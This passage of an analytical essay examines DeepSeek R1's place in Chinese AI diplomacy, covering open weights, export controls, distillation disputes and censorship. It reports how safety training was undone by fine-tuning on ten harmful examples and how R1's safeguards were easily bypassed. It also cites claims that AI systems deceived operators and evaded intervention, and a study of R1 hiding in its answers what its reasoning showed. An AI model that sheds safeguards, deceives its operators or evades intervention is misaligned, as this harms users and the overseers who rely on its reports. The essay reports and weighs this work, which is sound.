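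All this limits the third step, the claim that AI can be an international public good. Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be shut out. Published weights fit that description, but computing power does not, since a chip serving a bank in Jakarta cannot serve a clinic in Kampala at the same time. Fang and colleagues therefore also want basic computing power to be more widely available, with regional centres that would give developers shared time on machines. No company has a duty to publish its next model, so R1 shows that one expensive part of AI can be a public good for as long as somebody chooses to supply it.

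### Dependence on Chinese suppliers

R1 itself does little to make countries depend on Chinese technology, as some critics fear they will, because anyone with a copy can keep running it whatever DeepSeek does. Singapore's programme built on Llama before switching to Qwen, and could presumably switch again.

The risk is greater when the model comes with other products. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Huawei markets DeepSeek as part of its cloud services in South Africa and elsewhere in sub-Saharan Africa. A customer who wants to leave has to move its data and rebuild its systems. People who use DeepSeek's own app or online service also put their data under the company's control, possibly in China. They can largely avoid this by running the model on their own machines or with a supplier they trust, but the countries with the fewest data centres are least able to do this.

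Yao and colleagues warn that a country which commits early to one supplier's technology may later find it too expensive to switch. They are thinking mainly of large Western platforms, but the warning also applies to Chinese projects they support. They recommend exporting DeepSeek and other Chinese models together with Chinese computing systems, and they approvingly describe a Malaysian company that runs DeepSeek on Chinese chips. They do say that cooperation should avoid creating new dependence, and they suggest training local engineers and leaving countries free to choose between technologies.

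### Access is not a say in the rules

China's programme promises developing countries a part in writing the rules of AI, but access to R1 cannot give them that. Fang and colleagues treat this as a separate "rule divide", in which a few advanced economies write rules about the most powerful models while most developing countries care more about farming, health care and schools. Xue and Chen write that all countries have an equal right to take part in making the rules, however advanced their technology. They also suggest that countries with access to AI learn from using it which risks matter, and can then regulate it better. That is plausible, but expertise alone does not give a country a say in the rules. The Ugandans who built Sunflower can change their copy of Qwen as they like, but they have no influence over what Alibaba releases next or which chips Washington allows it to buy. A say in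 such decisions would have to come through the UN or a body such as WAICO.

Yu went further and claimed that other governments had already endorsed China's approach. Yu cited a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI from the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. More than 60 parties signed it, including China, but the United States and Britain did not. Yu took this to show "scant international support" for AI hegemony, and added that China's philosophy of governance was "widely recognized".

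But France hosted the summit with India, and China was one of many participants. Global Times, citing Reuters, reported just beforehand that negotiators were still working on a non-binding text that was to carry both American and Chinese signatures. Because they wanted wording that both countries could accept, signing did not mean siding with China against the United States. France also had its own reasons to promote open models, which Reuters listed among the areas where French industry had an advantage. The signatories did support inclusive AI, as China does, but so did the American-sponsored UN resolution of March 2024. Yu does not give the American or British reasons for refusing to sign, and without them we cannot infer anything about support for China from the refusals.

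### Fu Ying, Yoshua Bengio and the argument from safety

At a side event of the same summit, Fu Ying and Yoshua Bengio disagreed in public about whether openness makes AI safer. Fu is a former Chinese vice foreign minister and ambassador to Britain who now works at Tsinghua University. Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, had led the *International AI Safety Report*, which 96 experts wrote. According to BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*, Fu teased him that the report's Chinese translation ran to about 400 pages and she had not finished it.

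Fu argued that open source gives people "better opportunities to detect and solve problems", and that the big companies' secrecy makes people nervous. Bengio replied that open source also makes the technology available to criminals, but he conceded that, from a safety point of view, problems were easier to spot in DeepSeek than in ChatGPT. According to her institute's account, Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), Fu called open source beneficial "despite its risks". She repeated the point two weeks later in an article, *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (Fu, 2025), which also reported Bengio's objection fairly.

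The two agreed that openness makes faults easier to find and that criminals can exploit it. They disagreed about which effect matters more, and neither offered a measurement.

Outsiders have found faults in DeepSeek. Meinhardt and colleagues cite tests by the US government's AI evaluation centre, in which DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times as susceptible to attacks on their safeguards as comparable American models. The centre belongs to a rival government, but independent researchers also found the safeguards easy to bypass. These results support Fu's claim that outsiders can find problems, but they hardly suggest that openness made DeepSeek safe.

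Finding faults does not always require openness either. In a 2024 experiment that Gomes describes, researchers undid a model's safety training by training it further on as few as ten harmful examples. This worked on Llama 2, an open model, and on OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, where it cost less than $0.20. In response, OpenAI can screen the examples that customers submit or stop offering the service. Meta and DeepSeek can publish a better version, but they cannot recall the copies that people already have. Fu said that openness leads to prompt improvements, which may be true of the next release but not of those existing copies.

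Gomes still opposes simply restricting open models. He argues that a ban would drive users towards unsupervised channels and make poorer countries more dependent on foreign cloud companies, without removing the danger. He would rather build safeguards into the chips that run the models, backed by an international body. That may be a better long-term answer than free release or a ban, but chips already in use lack such safeguards, and he accepts that replacing or adapting them would be difficult. He also thinks the benefits of open weights for poorer countries can't be separated from the security risks.

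Some Chinese supporters of openness agree that it needs limits. Zhang Linghan told Global Times that the spread of open models made it urgent to prevent their misuse. Fang and colleagues want minimum safety standards, so that low barriers to entry do not lead to "high-risk diffusion". In the Fudan report, Yao and colleagues discuss Claude Mythos, a model that the American company Anthropic had restricted to selected users. It found more than ten thousand serious software flaws in its first month of testing. They write that if such technology became public, the flaws would be enough to paralyse critical infrastructure in a very short time. The same reasoning would apply to an equally capable Chinese model with open weights.

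### China's growing caution

China's leaders began to speak more openly about such dangers in 2026. In his Shanghai speech in July, Xi referred to "loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote in the DigiChina collection that this was his first known mention of that risk specifically for AI. She was unsure whether he meant, as Western safety researchers do, AI systems that pursue aims of their own. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group explained the change by saying that the danger seemed remote while Chinese models lagged, but that they are now close to the frontier. In August Xue and Chen wrote in the People's Daily that, in experiments, AI systems had deceived their operators and evaded intervention.

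Xi still encouraged open source in that speech, but officials were already discussing limits. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, described meetings between the commerce ministry and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. People familiar with the talks said the participants discussed restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, including open ones. In May, Chinese legal experts had proposed a tiered system. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice, more advanced technology would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China or remain unpublished.

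AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the commerce and science ministries then formally proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large models, on 16 October. Companies would have to register before exporting a listed technology. A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said that most AI technology would remain free to export. But China would ban the export of models trained on its "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data", according to ChinaTechNews in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). Public comment on the draft closed on 15 November.

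Under the draft rules, foreigners could keep using Chinese models through apps and websites without restriction, according to ChinaTechNews in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The controls would apply when a company transfers the underlying technology or someone installs it on servers abroad. Both arguments for openness depend on access to the technology itself. A Ugandan team needs the weights to adapt a model to its own languages, and a safety researcher learns more from the weights than from a chat window. An online service also leaves its users more dependent on the supplier.

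The ministries may have good security reasons for the controls, though Arcesati could not tell in July whether officials were more worried about dangerous AI or about losing valuable know-how. For now DeepSeek can continue as before. It and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, have already registered and received permission to release models openly and license them overseas, according to the same state-affiliated account. Liang described openness as a matter of culture before R1 came out, but under the draft rules it would also need the government's approval.

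## Does DeepSeek show that export controls fail and that China's system works?

Chinese officials and writers also used R1 to argue that American export controls cannot hold China back, and that China's political system offers a better path for AI than American capitalism. R1 showed that a company with restricted access to chips could come close to the performance of the best American models. But DeepSeek trained it on American hardware, and its founder has called the chip bans his main problem. The argument for the political system is weaker, because a hedge fund paid for R1 and the state's clearest influence on the model is censorship.

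### The argument against containment

Wang Yi's slogan of March 2025, "where there is blockade, there is breakthrough", is the shortest version of the first argument. In the transcript from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he adds that disrupting supply chains "will only lead to self-isolation". There is more of the reasoning in Global Times' *China's inclusive AI approach a response to Western tech curbs* (2025), a commentary from the month before. It runs roughly as follows:

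1. The United States and its allies restricted chip sales to keep their lead over China.
2. DeepSeek responded with cheaper algorithms, "breaking away from the traditional approach of high investment in computing power".
3. Western pressure therefore cannot derail Chinese AI, and has even made it more accessible to poorer countries.

Chinese officials conclude that Washington should cooperate instead of controlling exports. Some foreign observers also thought R1 had discredited American policy. The Internet Governance Project (2025), a research group at Georgia Tech, accused US policymakers of "doubling down on the multiple policy failures that DeepSeek exposed".

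### Nvidia's chips and Liang's complaint

DeepSeek trained R1 on 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took about 198 hours and the final model's training about 80, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. Nvidia designed the H800 for China to comply with the export controls of October 2022. Washington did not ban its sale there until 2023, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes. According to Wong's *DeepSeek success shouldn't be seen as a win for China*, DeepSeek also owned 10,000 older A100 chips, acquired before the controls began. Nvidia also gave DeepSeek technical help, according to John Moolenaar, the Republican head of the House China committee, who found this in records the committee had obtained (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Worked to 'Co-Design' DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says*, 2026).

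On this account, R1 shows what DeepSeek could do with chips it had bought legally. But American officials told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek also had "large volumes" of the more powerful H100, obtained after the ban, while Nvidia said that the company had used lawfully acquired H800s, according to CTV News. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reports a similar accusation from an unnamed official, that DeepSeek trained a later model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If these officials are right, some banned chips got past the controls, but DeepSeek probably still needed them despite its clever algorithms.

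Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, never suggested that export controls had failed. In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." He estimated that Chinese developers needed four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed a factor of two to weaker model design and training, and another factor of two to less efficient use of data.

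He seems to have held much the same view two years later. *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, by Zhang Yushuo, cites minutes of a 2026 investor meeting that quote him as saying, "The biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources." He attributed every difference in talent, models and applications to computing power. According to the minutes, DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the American leaders and had about a twentieth of their computing power. He reportedly added that even if DeepSeek spent all its new funding on computing, it could not afford to train a model as large as the biggest American ones.

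Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed the minutes, and Liang was talking to people whose money would pay for more chips. He also blamed lower Chinese investment, so the controls explain only part of the gap. Still, the minutes give a very different account of DeepSeek from Wang Yi's.

### What one efficient model can show

If the controls were meant to keep China from building advanced models at all, they had failed by January 2025. R1 doesn't show whether they slowed China down, because nobody knows what DeepSeek would have built with all the chips it wanted. DeepSeek could also buy H800s legally for about a year, so R1 was mainly a test of the looser early rules.

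Efficiency also doesn't make chips less valuable. Suppose an American laboratory has twenty times as many chips as a Chinese one, roughly the ratio in the minutes. If the Chinese laboratory doubles what it gets from each chip, the American advantage falls to ten to one. But if it then publishes the method, as DeepSeek often does, the American laboratory can adopt it and restore the original ratio.

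Wang Yi was probably right that scarcity encourages invention. In an unconfirmed transcript of the investor meeting, published by The Low Down, Liang says American companies have not learned to cut costs as well "because they don't have to do it". The controls may also strengthen Nvidia's Chinese competitors. According to the minutes, DeepSeek is adapting its models to Huawei's chips and considers Huawei's newest large system comparable to Nvidia's in performance and price. The main constraint is how much Huawei can produce. American limits on chipmaking tools are presumably one reason for that, so the controls still have an effect, but they could matter much less if Huawei finds a way to produce enough.

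Washington continues to tighten its export controls. In November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under US arms embargoes and required licences for five more countries, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the new rules also restrict remote access to advanced chips. Washington evidently thought that the earlier rules had left Chinese companies a way around them and that the chips were still worth withholding.

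Even if the export controls were useless, that would show only that the US should drop them. Cooperation on research or safety rules needs its own justification, such as a danger that neither country can manage alone.

### The dispute over distillation

In 2026 American officials offered another explanation for DeepSeek's success, that it had copied from American models. The main accusation came on 8 September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI said in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) that DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models, often through intermediaries that hid who was making the requests. The agencies said DeepSeek had done this since at least late 2024 to train V3 and R1. They called DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure misleading because it excludes the true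 cost of the data.

The agencies published little evidence. They name twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled, but at least eight, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, came out after R1's release in January 2025, so DeepSeek could have used them only for later versions. The list also omits OpenAI's o1, the reasoning model that R1 nearly matched. DeepSeek denies that R1 learned by copying other models' reasoning, but acknowledges that the web pages used to train its base model probably contained some AI-generated text, according to Particle.news' *Nature Publishes DeepSeek R1 Paper, Detailing $294,000 Training and H800 Cluster*.

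There is better evidence that distillation is common in China generally. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). In one project from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training one of Alibaba's Qwen models. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed.

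Chinese officials rejected the accusations and defended distillation. At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, they called it a standard technique and said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments, according to a US official cited by Reuters. Later that month, days after American threats of sanctions (The Straits Times, *China accuses US AI firms of using its data*, 2026), the commerce ministry said in a statement that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (CNA, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*, 2026). In September, the ministry accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

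The charge of a double standard does not account for whether the developer permits distillation. DeepSeek's licence explicitly allows others to distil R1, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to develop competitors. American companies can therefore distil R1 without breaking DeepSeek's terms, but Chinese companies that train rival models on Claude's answers generally break Anthropic's. Breaking those terms is not necessarily theft, though, because distillation is not illegal in itself.

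Xiao Qian, a scholar of international security and AI governance at Tsinghua University, had replied in April to earlier accusations in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*. She noted that distillation lowers costs, that its legal status is ambiguous and that American firms have used similar methods on each other. Her main argument was that when Washington treats a commercial dispute as a matter of national security, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google become "gatekeepers" that decide who may use advanced AI, and developing countries have fewer options. She feared that "security narratives" would become "tools of exclusion".

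Her worry about access was reasonable. Later in 2026, the US government used export controls to temporarily restrict foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, as Chen and Li mention. But she set aside whether the accusations against Chinese companies were "fully substantiated", and her argument about consequences has no bearing on whether they were. Supporting open models also doesn't imply that companies may train on closed ones without permission.

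If DeepSeek did rely heavily on American models, chip controls would be less effective, since Chinese developers could obtain some of the benefits of American computing power by querying American models. But Chinese self-reliance is also part of the argument against containment, and R1 would be weaker evidence of it. The Shanghai researchers warned that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others to make breakthroughs.

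### Self-reliance and open exchange

When a reporter asked about the September accusations, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning credited China's progress, in a single sentence, to "greater self-reliance" and its "commitment to open cooperation" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026*, 2026). These policies are compatible, because a country can develop its own chips as insurance and still want to buy foreign ones and share research.

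They are harder to reconcile as explanations of R1, because the more DeepSeek relied on Nvidia's chips and foreign research, the more R1 shows the value of exchange and the less it shows that China can manage alone. Wang Yi's slogan has a similar problem, because if blockades produce breakthroughs, China has less reason to want the export controls lifted. He could reply that the controls harm both countries without stopping China, but he would then be admitting that they harm China.

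An early commentary carried by China Daily gave a better account. It described DeepSeek as an innovation "standing on the shoulders of giants" that had absorbed and transformed international technology, and called the result "independent innovation + open collaboration". Liang took a similar view in 2024, when he said that "generations of Western-led tech communities" had created the progress Chinese companies profited from, and he wanted China to start contributing to it.

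### Socialist AI against monopoly capital

The editors of the *Beijing Cultural Review*, an influential intellectual journal, made a more ambitious argument in 2025. ChinAI's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?*, an issue of Jeffrey Ding's newsletter, presents their editorial with an analysis by Marianne Lu. The editors called DeepSeek's emergence a historic event for three reasons:

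1. It achieved breakthroughs with modest resources, so technological progress does not depend on huge amounts of capital.
2. Its open models are cheap to run locally and have spread quickly in education, health care and manufacturing.
3. It forced large technology companies to reconsider a strategy of dominance through intellectual property and capital.

They contrasted this with Silicon Valley, where they thought right-wing investors such as Peter Thiel had exaggerated the rivalry with China to win export controls abroad and deregulation at home. They hoped that "collective action under socialism" would protect social institutions from profit-driven AI.

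Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, objected to the editorial's "overly crude comparisons" and thought Chinese thinkers often misread American technology strategy. The facts support him, since openness does not divide neatly between socialist and capitalist countries. America's Meta was releasing open models before R1, while China's Baidu long preferred closed ones.

The editors' claim about capital has some support from Liang, who said in 2024 that "more investments do not equal more innovation" and that otherwise big firms would already have monopolised innovation. But DeepSeek began with thousands of expensive chips, and in 2026 it sought money from outside investors. A relatively small budget was enough to get close to the leaders once, but apparently not to keep up with them. The editors' claims about access and competition are more plausible, but those benefits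 come from R1's open weights, which a company in any political system could have published.

The link to socialism is the weakest part of the argument. DeepSeek's money came from High-Flyer, which prospered by exploiting the impulsive trades of China's small investors, according to a New York Times report cited by Fortune (2025). DeepSeek therefore relied on the same "profit-driven impulses of capital" that the editors condemn. Regulators may have helped by accident, since High-Flyer turned towards AI after a crackdown on funds like it. In the unconfirmed transcript of the 2026 meeting, Liang says that "the government won't give me a single cent". This can't be literally true of the money he was then raising, because China's national AI fund was one of the investors. However, the fund invested more than a year after R1 was released.

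A defender of China's system could reply that the state helped pay for the education of DeepSeek's staff. Fortune (2025) reports that Liang recruited from China's top universities, and he studied at Zhejiang University. He said the team behind DeepSeek-V2, a predecessor of R1, was entirely local and consisted mainly of recent graduates and doctoral students. This is good evidence that the state contributed something. But other Chinese companies could hire from the same universities, and Liang complained that most preferred quick profits to original research. The United States also funds universities, so DeepSeek's staff are better evidence for public spending on education than for socialism.

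### What domestic rules put into the model

China's rules for generative AI require content to conform to state ideology. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), by Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara of the University of Southern California, examined R1 for effects of such controls. In February and March 2025, the researchers asked R1, in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics from China Digital Times, an archive of censored material. Each topic was linked to at least one article that Chinese authorities had suppressed. They also asked about 20 topics unrelated to China, such as the death of Queen Elizabeth II. R1 shows its reasoning separately from its answer, so they could check what appeared in the reasoning but was missing from the answer.

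R1 gave no answer on 12 of the sensitive topics (1.9%). On another 72 (11.1%), the reasoning mentioned the topic but the answer contained none of its keywords. Neither happened with the 20 comparison topics. R1 most often avoided topics related to law enforcement, politics and history, and it avoided none related to science or the environment. Most of the evasive answers concerned criticism of the government or its leaders, or calls for collective action.

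The researchers then gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3 and compared V3's answer with R1's. On 52 of the 286 topics about particular events, V3 used "transparency" and R1 did not. The researchers also suspected propaganda because R1 used words such as "innovation" more often than V3 on general topics. This is weaker evidence, since such words are common in ordinary Chinese business writing.

R1 discussed most sensitive topics at least in part. The study did not test an American model in the same way, and counting keywords can miss paraphrases. But material missing from R1's answers often appeared in its reasoning, which suggests that something suppressed it later. The media scholar Haiqing Yu argues in *Open source and under control* (2025) that DeepSeek is limited by the controlled data it learned from. The study complicates that argument, because R1's training data evidently covered many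 of the subjects it avoided.

Wong responds to complaints about censorship by saying that critics can run DeepSeek on their own machines. Doing so would avoid any filter in DeepSeek's online service, which Qiu and colleagues used for their tests, but would not remove any censorship trained into the model's weights. Qiu and colleagues cite another study that found much more censorship in the small, downloadable models DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Users can change this by training a copy further, but they first have to notice the problem. A school abroad that adopts such a model may therefore import Chinese political restrictions, which is hard to reconcile with the editors' claim that DeepSeek represents AI "compatible with society".

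### Chinese doubts about the national reading

Wong, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, argued in the South China Morning Post that R1's success was neither a win for China nor a loss for the United States. He credited a mixture of Silicon Valley-style entrepreneurship, Chinese talent and intellectual openness, and concluded that R1 showed the value of cooperation between the two countries on developing and governing AI. R1's history supports his conclusion about development, since DeepSeek used American chips and published its methods. It gives less support to his conclusion about governance, because people can buy chips and read papers without agreeing on rules.

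Wang Xingfu, a philosopher at Fudan University, took a view closer to that of the *Beijing Cultural Review*. In *AI 时代的技术突破与风险反思* (2025) ("Technological breakthroughs and reflections on risk in the AI era"), he wrote that DeepSeek had cast a shadow over America's technological monopoly and its investors' hopes of profit. But he attributed this to the models' performance, low cost and free release, which are easier to verify than the benefits of a political system.

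His Fudan colleague Xu Yingjin was more critical of DeepSeek itself. In *"人机对齐问题"对 DeepSeek 提出的哲学挑战* ("The philosophical challenge that the alignment problem poses to DeepSeek"), Xu argues that an AI system should preserve harmless assumptions that differ between cultures while filtering out harmful prejudice. He defines a prejudice as an assumption that someone keeps despite obvious counterexamples. Detecting one therefore requires looking at how a system processes information, and he thinks large language models cannot strike the right balance because they are designed to imitate behaviour. Xu uses DeepSeek as an example of large language models in general, so his objection applies equally to ChatGPT.
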